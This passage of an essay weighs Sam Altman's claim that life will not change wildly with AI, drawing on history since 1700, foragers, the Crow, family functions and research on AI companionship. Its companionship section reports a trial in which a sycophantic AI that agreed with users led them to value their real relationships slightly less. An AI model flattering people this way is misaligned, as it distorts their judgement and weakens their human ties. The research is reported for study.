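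Men who did no work for the market worked about 45 to 47 hours a week, and those who worked entirely for the market worked another 10 to 15. Women worked about 53 hours whether or not they were involved in markets. When Bhui and colleagues added survey data from 14 industrialised countries, the pattern was similar, with a clear rise of about ten hours for men and little or no change for women.

The study partly supports Sahlins. Markets seem to go with longer hours, at least for men, and the Efe of the Ituri Forest, the group closest to full-time foraging, worked less than all but one of the other societies. But 45 hours a week is more than six hours a day, every day, and 53 is more than seven. Only one of the eight groups lived mainly by foraging, so the study is more informative about markets than about foragers. It also shows only a correlation between market work and long hours, which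 could have several causes.

The Agta of the northern Philippines allow a closer comparison, because some of them have taken up farming while their neighbours still forage. *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (2019), a news release about work by the anthropologist Mark Dyble and others, reports that a team lived with the Agta over two years and recorded their activities at regular intervals between six in the morning and six in the evening. The farmers worked about ten hours a week longer than the foragers, and the change affected women most. Both groups share a language and a landscape, which rules out many other explanations. The first farmers, ten thousand years ago, may not have seen the same increase in work, because today's foragers trade with farmers and often live on land that nobody else wanted.

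Foragers don't seem to spend the time they save on sleep. Researchers measured average sleep of between 5.9 and 6.7 hours a night among three African foraging peoples, the San, the Hadza and the BaYaka. Fajzel and colleagues cite a worldwide average of 7.5 hours for adults who wear sleep trackers.

The word "affluent" also leaves out child mortality. Twenty of the populations behind Volk and Atkinson's estimate that nearly half of children died were foragers. A forager woman may have had more free time than an English farmer's wife and spent some of it mourning a child. A comparison of hours alone would miss these losses.

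### How far the hours moved

We can't use D, the share of the day that has moved, to settle the time standard for England in 1700, because nobody then kept diaries of whole days for a cross-section of the population. The court records that Whittle and colleagues used cover work but not sleep or leisure, and only 13 percent of the tasks have an hour recorded. Bhui and colleagues quote the historian John Hatcher's lament that "it may never prove possible" to measure the total labour of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century England with any accuracy.

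Comparing poor and rich countries today is a rough substitute for comparing pre-industrial and modern lives. Fajzel and colleagues found that growing and collecting food takes more than an hour a day in poor countries, averaged over everyone, and less than five minutes in rich ones. People in the richest countries spend about 1.2 fewer hours a day on it than people in the poorest. They spend about 1.5 more hours on meals, recreation, media and socialising combined, about 0.4 more on trade, finance, law and government, and about 0.1 more on building and repairing infrastructure.

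The gains listed here total 2.0 hours, so D is at least 2.0/24, or 0.08, and may be higher if other activities also grew. This minimum is surprisingly small, a little below the 0.10 for people who retire.

One reason is that wealth barely changes how much time people spend on many daily activities. Cooking, eating, washing and travelling take about 4.5 hours a day in rich and poor countries alike, or 30 percent of the time people are awake. This is surprising for travel, because so much technology exists to shorten it, but people seem to have used faster transport to go further. The Johnsons' trip to Chester would now take a quarter of an hour by car, yet many people spend an hour driving to work.

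Time use also differs among rich countries. In the national surveys behind *Gender differences in time use across age groups*, which date from 2005 to 2015, men in Spain reported 524 minutes of sleep a day and men in South Korea 473. That difference alone makes D between the two countries at least 0.035. Few people would say it makes Spanish and South Korean lives wildly different.

A farmer in Malawi today, who may have a phone and vaccinated children, is a poor substitute for an English villager of 1700. But the choice of categories is a larger problem, as the figures from Bhui and colleagues show. At one end of the statistical trend, a man works 45 hours a week, all for his own household; at the other, a man works 55 hours, all for the market. If work counts as one activity, ten hours out of 168 have moved, and D is 0.06. If working for one's own family and working for money count as two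 activities, 55 hours have moved, and D is 0.33. Few real men are at either end, but the choice of categories matters for everyone in between. The Industrial Revolution changed what work people did, and for whom, much more than it changed how many hours they worked.

### Whether life got better

Two writers have tried to judge whether life improved as well as changed. One is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and has reviewed the evidence in a series of essays. In *Has life gotten better?*, he is fairly confident that life improved for humans in the industrial era, especially in countries that are now rich, but he concludes that it did not improve for animals. That exception matters to anyone who counts the chickens and pigs on modern farms, though none of the five standards includes them.

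Karnofsky is much less sure that life improved over the ten thousand years before industrialization. His answer in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* is "Ehhhh". Most data on quality of life goes back no further than about 1700. The little that exists for earlier times mostly suggests that incomes and technology advanced slowly, without any clear improvement in health or nutrition.

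The quality of life before farming is even more uncertain. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, Karnofsky treats it as one of the hardest things in the inquiry to get a sense of, though that period covers most of human existence. He has also written that he would want to know if the period really had been a sort of paradise, because people should then try harder to recover what made it so.

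Luke Muehlhauser, who worked with Karnofsky at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the same history. He settled on six measures with decent estimates of the world average going back thousands of years: life expectancy, income per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, the energy people captured per day, the capacity to make war, and the share of people living in a democracy. When he plotted them together, human well-being looked "pretty awful by modern standards" until the Industrial Revolution, after which most of what people care about got vastly better within a century or two.

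The two reviews support each other less than they might, because their authors were colleagues and drew on many of the same sources. Muehlhauser's choice of measures also somewhat favours his conclusion. Captured energy and war-making capacity measure power, so a chart that includes them will show the industrial age as a leap whether or not anyone was happier. He also wanted figures on happiness, social life and slavery, but couldn't find usable ones. This is a serious gap, because if people in 1700 had closer friendships or a firmer place in their village than people do today, his chart would not show it.

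In *The Experience of Work in Early Modern England*, the historians Whittle, Hailwood and colleagues (2025) call for more thought about what people have lost, as well as gained, from three centuries of economic development. Still, it is hard to think of a loss that would outweigh the survival of the third of children who would once have died. Anyone arguing for such a loss would have to say what it was and show that the villagers had it.

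### The five standards applied

The table gives the result of each standard for two comparisons, both with a resident of a rich country today.

| Standard | English villager around 1700 | Forager |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Time | Small change in broad categories, large if household and market work count separately | Men probably work longer now, women about as long |
| Welfare | Very large change, mostly for the better | Very large change, mostly for the better |
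| Role | Changed: people depend on strangers more and on neighbours and children less | Changed in the same direction, and further |
| Control | Changed: most people have more legal rights and more say in government | Unclear |

The time entries rely on substitutes, as explained above. The welfare entries are the firmest. Life expectancy has roughly doubled since 1700, so by Jones and Klenow's formula welfare would have doubled even if nobody had become richer or better fed.

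The role standard takes more judgement to apply. Margaret Johnson had to go to someone else in the village to light her candle. Her neighbours got their perry from her, and her husband could hardly have prepared the meat for market alone in the dark. People in rich countries also depend on others for light and drink, but on power engineers and bottling-plant workers they will never meet. The role of children has changed most. At sixteen, Thomas was a working member of a household that needed him, while a sixteen-year-old today is usually at school, supported at considerable expense by a family that loves them.

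The Industrial Revolution didn't make most adults unnecessary. Machines took over spinning and threshing, and people found other paid work. According to Fajzel and colleagues, the world's labour force still works an average of 41 hours a week. The change since 1700 is therefore a good test of whether a standard can detect people being needed in new ways, but it doesn't show what life would be like if they were hardly needed at all.

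Villagers had less control than modern people in most respects. No woman and only a minority of men could vote for a member of Parliament. Magistrates could order craftsmen into the fields at harvest, and a poor family that moved to another parish risked being sent back. But many villagers worked for themselves or took a turn as constable or overseer of the poor, and they may have had more control than a warehouse worker whose employer times each task. This is why the table entry is "most people have more". The entry for foragers is "unclear" because many bands had no chief and people could leave if they disliked the company, but nobody has measured how much say women or the young had, especially in the distant past.

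### What Altman's standard has to accept

People in 1700 loved their families, made things, played games and swam. Anyone who calls the 2030s "not wildly different" because people will still do these things must also say that life in 1700 was not wildly different from life now, despite the Industrial Revolution.

If a fall in child mortality from a third to about one in two hundred doesn't count as a wild difference, then a rise back to a third wouldn't count either. Parents in 1700 loved the children they lost, so love of family, which is on Altman's list, would continue through either change.

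The claim could instead be that the Industrial Revolution was a wild change and that the 2030s will bring a smaller one. That is a better claim, but it needs a standard other than the list of activities, which doesn't distinguish the two changes. If the standard is welfare, the claim would be that the next decade will alter health and length of life less than the last three centuries did, which allows a great deal of change. If the standard is control, it would be that people will keep most of the control they have gained since 1700.

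On the time standard, D was 0.375 for the invented worker whose paid work disappears. It was at least 0.08 for the poor-to-rich comparison, and 0.33 for even the most dramatic version of the shift from household to market work. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the invented day belongs to one working adult and the 0.08 to whole populations. Still, they suggest that the end of paid work could rearrange an adult's day more than the whole move from the village to the modern city did. That adult would still pass Altman's test and would have more time to swim in lakes.

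## How the speed of change affects the judgement

The move from the village to the modern city took more than three hundred years, so nobody lived through all of it. A spinner born in 1770 might have watched the mills arrive, but her grandmother had never seen one, and her great-grandchildren grew up with railways and took them for granted. The same total change would have seemed very different to someone who lived through it all.

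### Five centuries in five years

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, expects that there will eventually be trillions of AIs that think and act at least a hundred times faster than people. To convey what living alongside them might feel like if all goes well, he imagines a typical person who lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else. To this person, the five centuries feel like five years.

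The first year, which runs to 1620, is full of news. Henry VIII breaks with Rome in February, Mary burns Protestants in May, and by the end of that month Elizabeth has made England Protestant again. The Spanish Armada sails in September. But in December people still read by candlelight, travel by horse and send letters, as they did in January.

The fourth year covers 1820 to 1920. Railways appear in January and are everywhere by February. The traveller moves to a city to work in a factory, hears a voice through a telephone in July and sees electric light in August. The Wright brothers fly in November, and a month later the Great War kills several of his friends. When he looks back at the end of the year, it "feels like a different world".

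Kokotajlo changes only how long English history feels. The first year would easily pass the activity and time standards despite the religious upheaval, but it would be a very poor guide to the next four.

The analogy exaggerates in one respect. The traveller is the only slow person in England, so a wife he married in January would probably be dead by the summer. People living among fast AIs would still have friends and family who aged at the same rate as they did. But the analogy captures the loss of control well. A five-year parliament would seem to him to last eighteen days, and Parliament might repeal a law before he had made up his mind about it.

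It also assumes that as much change lies ahead as occurred in the last five hundred years, and that the world speeds up as much as the thinking does. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, wheat still takes a season to grow, and concrete has to set. If such delays cut the speed-up from a hundredfold to tenfold, five centuries of change would take fifty years, which still fits inside one life.

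### One smooth curve

Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He thinks the singularity happens "bit by bit" and that living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

The first part is true of any exponential curve, meaning one that grows by the same percentage every year. If output grows at a rate g, then over T years it is multiplied by

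(1 + g)^T

whatever the starting date. The curve therefore looks the same from every point on it. Take growth of 2 percent a year and call today's output 1. Seventy years from now output will be 4, and seventy years ago it was 0.25. The rise ahead is 3 and the rise behind is only 0.75, so the future looks steep and the past looks flat.

Growth of 20 percent a year gives exactly the same picture, with 4 ahead and 0.25 behind, except that each is about seven and a half years away instead of seventy. Altman's description fits both curves equally well, so we can't use it to work out how much will change within one life, which depends on the growth rate.

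| Growth per year | Time to double | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple after 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | 4 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 | 30 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 | About 350,000 |

The top row is close to recent history. The review *slouching towards utopia* quotes the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimate that humanity's technological capabilities doubled every thirty-five years after 1870. The bottom row is an illustration, not a forecast, because probably nothing grows that fast for seventy years. But at 20 percent a year, the roughly fifteenfold rise in English incomes since 1700 would take only fifteen years, so a child born at the start would still be at school when it was complete.

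Output could grow rapidly without changing how people live. A family could become six times richer and keep the same working hours, friends and quarrels. The arithmetic only shows how little time people might have to adjust to whatever does change.

Altman also expects progress to keep accelerating, which creates a further difficulty for his argument. If the growth rate itself is rising, each decade contains more change than the last, and the curve no longer looks the same from every point. This weakens his main evidence. He asks readers to compare how unlikely something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like. They were manageable for most people, but on his own account the next five should bring more change.

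Progress is not always smooth either. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) looked for technologies that had jumped ahead of their past trend, and found several that gained more than a century's worth of progress at once. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, then jumped in height when the Egyptians began building pyramids. The first transatlantic telegraph brought a similar jump in the speed of sending a short message. Some trends also stop. Ships were once growing so fast that a simple projection had them reaching unlimited size by the late 1860s, but after the *Great Eastern* nobody built a larger one for about forty years. Grace warned that much of the data was unreliable and that the method involved many judgements.

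Such jumps may well average out across a whole economy, as Altman could reply, but individuals still go through them. A translator whose trade disappears in eighteen months has experienced a sudden change.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is less reassuring than some other AI developers, and expects change on a scale nobody alive has experienced. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) wrote that slowing the technology to give people more time would probably be good if it were possible, but that companies and countries are locked in competition instead.

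### Shifting baselines

How large a change looks also depends on what people remember. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. Fish stocks could therefore collapse over several generations without any one generation seeing more than a modest decline.

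The habit can affect official decisions. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, British conservation officials set restoration goals in 2012 for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, using data from the previous ten years and so leaving out two centuries of losses.

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages saw their environment. Of the 64 results that pointed clearly in one direction, 55 showed that older people had a higher baseline, meaning they remembered a richer or healthier environment as normal. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80 percent fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest.

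The evidence is broad but not very deep. Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result but not its size, and about four-fifths of the results came from fishers, farmers and others in similar work. Some of the studies asked people how much change they had noticed, and older people have had longer to notice it. Applying any of this to family life or work is an extrapolation, though a natural one. Few parents in rich countries today think a child is lucky to reach the age of five, as many would have in 1700.

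If the transition takes ten years, however, there won't be time for generational forgetting, because nearly every adult at the end will remember the beginning. Personal amnesia, in which people misjudge how much has changed in their own experience, could still hide the change from them. Altman's remark that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes" describes something similar. Once a new arrangement is in place, status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever already exists, also makes people more likely to favour it.

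A rapid transition would probably seem largest to people who were adults before it began, while their grandchildren would not see it as a change at all. A survey in 2060 might find that most people considered their lives normal, but that would be weak evidence of whether Altman was right in 2025, because the respondents would be using a different baseline from his.

### Heaps and ships

Gradual change creates a logical problem as well as a psychological one. In the ancient sorites paradox, taking one grain of sand from a heap can't turn it into something else. But if that is true every time, removing grains one by one still leaves a heap when only a single grain remains.

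The same reasoning can be applied to ways of life. If no single day makes life wildly different, then life in 2035 will not be wildly different from life in 2025, and life now is not wildly different from life in 1700. Almost all philosophers agree that this conclusion is false, but they disagree about which step is wrong. Some think there is an exact grain at which the heap disappears, though nobody can know which one, while others think that being a heap is a matter of degree.

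The remedy is to measure from a fixed date instead of from the day before. Suppose D, the share of the day that has moved from one activity to another, rises by 0.0001 a day, always in the same direction. Nobody would notice a daily change of less than nine seconds. After ten years, though, D is about 0.365, nearly as much as for the invented worker who lost all nine hours of paid work. Altman accepts the principle when he discusses the social contract, since he expects that in a few decades the gradual changes "will have amounted to something big".

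A related puzzle is the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals remain. Whether it is still the same ship is a separate question from how similar it is to the original. The House of Commons is the same institution that sat in 1700, in the sense that it never stopped existing, but a member from that year would be astonished to find women in it. A way of life could likewise continue without a break and still end up almost entirely different.

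In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) said he thinks people will have to rebuild practically every institution, and that this will be the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. He said one think tank was already advertising for a single person who would use AI agents to do the work of a whole think tank. He also suggested that two-thirds of London's well-paid lawyers, consultants and similar professionals could be "toast" within 20 to 25 years. He isn't sure people will rebuild well, and gave the example of Buffalo, New York, where he finds the buildings from before 1940 gorgeous and the ones from after the Second World War horrible.

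Cowen expects the work to be slow. Some people he knows at Anthropic think it will all happen within a year or two. He thinks they are very wrong, because "the human bottlenecks are slow". The United States took forty years to distribute electricity properly. Cowen doesn't think AI will take that long, but he is convinced it will take more than two years.

This argument is reasonable for institutions that people convert from within. A hospital has to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and persuade patients, and more intelligence doesn't make its committees meet more often. The argument is weaker if new organisations run mostly by AI can bypass the old ones, as online shops bypassed department stores. Amodei also points out that limits which are firm in the short run may give way later. For example, very capable AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments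 on live animals. Bottlenecks that people deliberately keep, such as a law requiring a human judge, are the most likely to last, but only while people have the power to keep them.

Even Cowen's schedule is fast by historical standards. A London solicitor who is thirty now would see most of his 25-year upheaval before retiring.

### The Crow after the buffalo

The philosopher Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope* (2006) is about the Crow, buffalo hunters of the American West whose way of life ended within a single lifetime. The United States pushed them into settling on a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century. Their chief, Plenty Coups, was born around 1848 and lived until 1932. Late in life he said that when the buffalo went away, the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened."

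Lear takes the last sentence almost literally, as the philosopher Charles Taylor explained in a 2007 review for The New York Review of Books. A Crow warrior won honour by "counting coups", above all by planting a stick in the ground in front of an enemy and defending that line or dying there. On the reservation, after war and hunting had ended, a man could still plant the stick, but nothing he did with it could count as a coup. Lear compares two diners who can't order a buffalo burger. One is told that the last buffalo is dead. The other lives after restaurants have ceased to exist, so nothing she says would be "ordering".

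The loss affected much more than warfare. Children took their names from famous exploits, women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and prayers were largely about war. A father could still bring up a son, but Taylor asks what fatherhood meant once he could not pass on the skills of a warrior. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." Yet the Crow still had families and food, so judged by a list as coarse as Altman's, their lives had gone on.

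The Crow also suffered enormous losses by the welfare and control standards, so it is hard to say how much of their despair came from the loss of meaning alone. The Montana Office of Public Instruction's *Crow Reservation Timeline* (2017) records that smallpox helped cut the tribe from an estimated 10,000 people in 1830 to about 2,000 by mid-century. Crow land shrank from 38 million acres in 1851 to 2.3 million in 1904, and in 1883 officials threatened to withhold rations from parents who kept their children out of school.

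In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear described his book as an exercise in working out what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was trying to say something true. Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objected that Lear doesn't distinguish a way of life that has become impossible from one that has become unintelligible. Someone whose lover dies still understands the love and wants it back, whereas someone who has fallen out of love may wonder what she ever saw in him. In Dreyfus's view, both diners are like the bereaved lover, since both could miss buffalo burgers.

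Superintelligence seems more likely to make things impossible than unintelligible, at least at first. If every household received a good income from machines whatever its members did, nothing a father did would count as providing for his children, though he would still understand what providing was and might miss it.

The analogy fails in several places. A foreign government imposed the change on the Crow and took their land. Many people may welcome AI, though others will have no more choice than the Crow did. Taylor also points out that modern lives have more separate parts. A violinist who loses the whole world of classical concerts loses a great deal, but she can still do well as a wife, a campaigner or a member of a church, whereas a Crow warrior had no second career. These other roles offer some protection, but Taylor was imagining the loss of one occupation at a time. Superintelligence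 could make people redundant in most occupations at once, and the violinist would then have to rely on the parts of her life that don't depend on her being the best at anything.

The Crow recovered some of what they had lost. Plenty Coups led them into farming, urged the young to go to university, and took delegations to Washington to defend their land. About a century after the old life ended, the Field Museum in Chicago held its first exhibition with a Crow curator, Nina Sanders. Lear says in the University of Notre Dame interview that a tribal leader told Sanders afterwards, "You have counted coups today," a use of the phrase that Plenty Coups could not have foreseen.

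But it took them a hundred years, and people living through the transition might not have as long. Cowen imagines citizens arguing over which institutions deserve authority in a world of strong AI, settling the matter, and having to start again three months later because new models have come out. New ways of earning honour could become obsolete just as quickly, before anyone had time to get good at them.

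## Families

For most people, family is the largest part of life in which nobody ranks them. A child doesn't compare his mother with other mothers before loving her. Love of family is therefore probably the safest item on Altman's list. But family members also do work for each other, and machines could take over that work without making them love each other less.

### The work families do

In the 1930s the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that the family was losing its functions one after another to factories, schools and governments, and that providing affection was the main one left. Families never did everything themselves, as English villages already had poor relief in 1700 and many households hired servants. But families have clearly lost functions to other institutions over time.

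| Work | Who did most of it in England around 1700 | Who does most of it in rich countries now |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a living | The household, on a farm or in a trade | Employers, who pay each member separately |
| Raising and teaching children | Parents, and masters who took in adolescents | Parents, with nurseries and schools |
| Nursing the sick and old | Relatives and neighbours | Hospitals for serious illness, relatives for much daily care |
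| Insuring against misfortune | Relatives, then the parish | Governments and insurers, then relatives |
| Giving company | The household and the village | Relatives and friends |

Production moved furthest out of the home. A couple like the Johnsons, who cut up their meat together before dawn, would now probably work for two different employers. Teaching moved out when governments made school compulsory, as England did in 1880. Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889, and other countries followed.

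Hospitals have taken over only part of nursing from families. They treat heart attacks, but relatives still do much of the washing, lifting and driving to appointments. In many of the mostly rich countries of the OECD, women make up three in five caregivers aged 50 and over, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *By 2060, U.S. Population Will Be Younger Than Almost Half the World's* (2026).

Of the family's functions, companionship has moved outside the family the least. A rich widow could always hire a companion, but until recently nobody could buy cheap, patient conversation at any hour.

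### What machines could take next

Software can already do some of the work that families do by talking. A child stuck on fractions can ask a chatbot instead of her father, and a superintelligent tutor would explain them better than nearly any father could. AI agents can take on the errands that in many families fall to one daughter, such as booking her mother's appointments and arguing with the insurance company.

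Parents would next lose their role as breadwinners if AI systems took over most productive work. Families would also no longer be needed as insurance if everyone had a secure income, since a bankrupt brother, for example, wouldn't have to move in with relatives. Whether everyone had such an income would depend more on politics than on engineering.

Physical care will probably take longer to automate. A robot that bathes a frail man or changes a toddler must be strong and very gentle, and someone has to build, test and pay for millions of them. Better medicine might also reduce the need for this care by preventing dementia or strokes.

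Raising small children may be the hardest work to hand over to machines, because affection is part of the work. In a trial that began around 2000, researchers in Bucharest randomly assigned half of 136 young children in Romanian orphanages to foster families. The fostered children later scored higher on intelligence tests and formed more secure attachments than those who stayed. Children evidently need steady carers as well as food and shelter. Nobody has tested whether a machine could be such a carer, and a trial on infants would be hard to justify ethically.

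### Affection without dependence

History provides some evidence about whether people go on loving relatives they no longer need. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer described how, between the 1870s and the 1930s, American children went from earning wages their parents counted on to earning nothing. If anything, parents seem to have become more attached to their children. Couples who wanted to adopt had once asked for strong older boys, and now they asked for babies. But parents also had fewer children over the same decades.

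Something similar happened with the elderly. According to the economists Kathleen McGarry and Robert Schoeni, the share of elderly American widows living with their adult children fell from 59 percent in 1940 to 20 percent in 1990, while the share living alone rose from 18 percent to 62 percent. Rising incomes, especially from Social Security pensions, explained nearly half of the growth in living alone. Most of these widows presumably still loved their children, but many preferred to live separately once they could afford to.

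Martina Brandt, Klaus Haberkern and Marc Szydlik used a survey of older Europeans to compare what adult children do for their parents in different welfare states. Children in Scandinavia, where public services are generous, were more likely to help with shopping, housework and forms, while those in Italy and Spain were more likely to provide physical care. This suggests that when the state takes on the heavier care, families keep helping in lighter ways.

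However, parents and children in southern Europe live closer together and see each other more often than those in the north, so dependence may keep people in each other's company. Dependence may also explain little of the difference, since the historian David Reher traced the contrast between strong southern and weaker northern family ties back centuries, long before state pensions existed.

In the 1970s the United States ran an experiment that could in principle have settled this dispute. It guaranteed a minimum income to families in Seattle and Denver for several years. The first analysts found that couples with the guarantee separated considerably more often, which suggested that the need for money had been holding some marriages together. In 1990 Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the data and concluded that the guarantee had no such effect. Even if the first analysts were right,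 a marriage that ends as soon as both partners can afford to leave probably already lacked affection.

On this evidence, when relatives depend on each other less, who lives with whom and how many children people have change more than whether relatives love each other. But these precedents removed only some of the practical reasons relatives need each other. The widow in her own flat still minded the grandchildren, and her daughter still drove her to the doctor. No society has yet removed nearly all of those reasons at once.

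### Fewer relatives

Families were shrinking long before chatbots existed. Census figures reported in Axios' *Historic first* (2026) show that more than 71 percent of the world's people lived in countries with fertility at or below replacement in 2023, up from 45 percent ten years earlier. Replacement is the level that keeps a population steady, about 2.1 births per woman. bne IntelliNews' *The baby bust* puts fertility below that level in more than two-thirds of the world's 195 states.

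The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the global fertility rate has probably fallen below replacement in 2026, about twenty years before the United Nations expected it. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they considered income, housing, childcare, education and urbanisation, and found that none fits the pattern. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in a single year, yet its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. So an income from machines might not raise birth rates either. It could still do more than Singapore's subsidies, because it would also give parents time by freeing them from having to work.

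Low fertility means fewer siblings, cousins, nieces and nephews, as well as fewer children. A child with no siblings will have no nieces or nephews by blood, and her children will have no cousins on her side. *Projections of human kinship for all countries* (Alburez-Gutierrez, Williams and Caswell, 2023) estimates how many living relatives people will have. It uses United Nations birth and death rates in a model that follows each type of relative year by year, run 1,000 times per country to allow for uncertainty about the future. The table gives the average number of living relatives of a 65-year-old woman, with the range that held 80 percent of the projections.

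| Place | 1950 | 2095 | Range for 2095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 41 | 25 | 19 to 35 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 56 | 18 | 15 to 23 |
| Europe and North America | 25 | 16 | 13 to 19 |
| Zimbabwe | 82 | 24 | 18 to 32 |
| Italy | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |

The count includes relatives from great-grandparents to great-grandchildren and out to cousins, but not husbands or in-laws. It also doesn't account for migration. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right about births, the figures for 2095 are probably too high.

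The mix of relatives in a family will also change. A Chinese girl born in 1950 had on average about 11 cousins and 1.7 living great-grandparents, while one born in 2095 will have about one cousin and five living great-grandparents. Such a family is historically unusual. *Grandmotherhood across the demographic transition*, a study of Finnish records from the nineteenth century to the 1950s, found that 36 percent of children had no living maternal grandmother at birth.

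More great-grandparents won't necessarily mean more help. As Alburez-Gutierrez and colleagues point out, many will be too frail to look after a child and will need care themselves, from a generation with few siblings to share the work. The U.S. Census Bureau expects the share of the world's population aged 65 and over to rise from 10.5 percent in 2025 to 19.6 percent in 2060.

This affects how we should judge machines that do family work. Without a robot to help him dress, a childless man of 85 would have a paid carer or nobody, so the robot has not displaced a son or daughter.

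### Company from machines

Estimates of how many people already turn to AI for company vary, mainly because survey questions differ. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. The share was one in five among those under thirty, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that only 4 percent used them for companionship.

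Surveys that ask broader questions find larger numbers. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults online have significant social or emotional interactions with AI. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that 31 percent of these users consider the chatbot a friend, but 59 percent would rather talk to friends or family and 11 percent prefer the AI.

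Young people who have AI companions mostly seem to have them alongside human friends. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people in several countries, 33 percent had an AI companion and about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Since only about 7 percent lacked such a friendship, at least about 26 percent of respondents must have had both.

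The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* (2026) reports that 15 percent of Americans aged 18 to 30 who have a partner regularly talk to a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. Their real relationships tended to be less stable, but people who are unhappy with their partners may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

In the best-known trial, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. By the end, people were very slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less, but everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. Those who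 talked to it longest were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose friends have moved away may talk to a chatbot more for that reason.

The topics were assigned at random, so they give firmer evidence. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared whom people wanted to talk to about personal matters before and after the same trial. Among those who had discussed personal topics with ChatGPT, the preference for a human fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Neither changed much among those who had discussed impersonal topics. These are stated preferences, and people may not act on them.

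AI companions can make people feel better for a while. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person.

The benefit is harder to find over several weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to spend 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 183 participants, and that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

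In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a larger trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings so that it acted more or less eager for a relationship. The eager versions left people sadder when conversations ended but had no measurable effect on their loneliness or social ties.

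Flattery may do more harm than warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Participants discussed personal problems with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or argued back, while another group used no AI. People whose AI agreed with them became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their real social contacts at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral AI group, but spent no less time with other people.

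Studies that follow people for a year are less reassuring but can't show what causes what. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. People who used chatbots more felt more isolated later, but on a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted later chatbot use and not the reverse.

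In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, the most informative trial for families, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, and blocked the assistants with a browser extension. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. People in that group also met more people in person and worked about as many hours as before. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

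The effect is small, and the trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and about 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the other. Mood and general well-being didn't improve. But most of these people had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company, and some said that without it they had gone back to asking other people, including relatives for recipes. A man who calls his mother to ask how long to roast a chicken also hears about her knee. If he no longer needs to ask, he may speak to her less, even if he loves her as much as ever.

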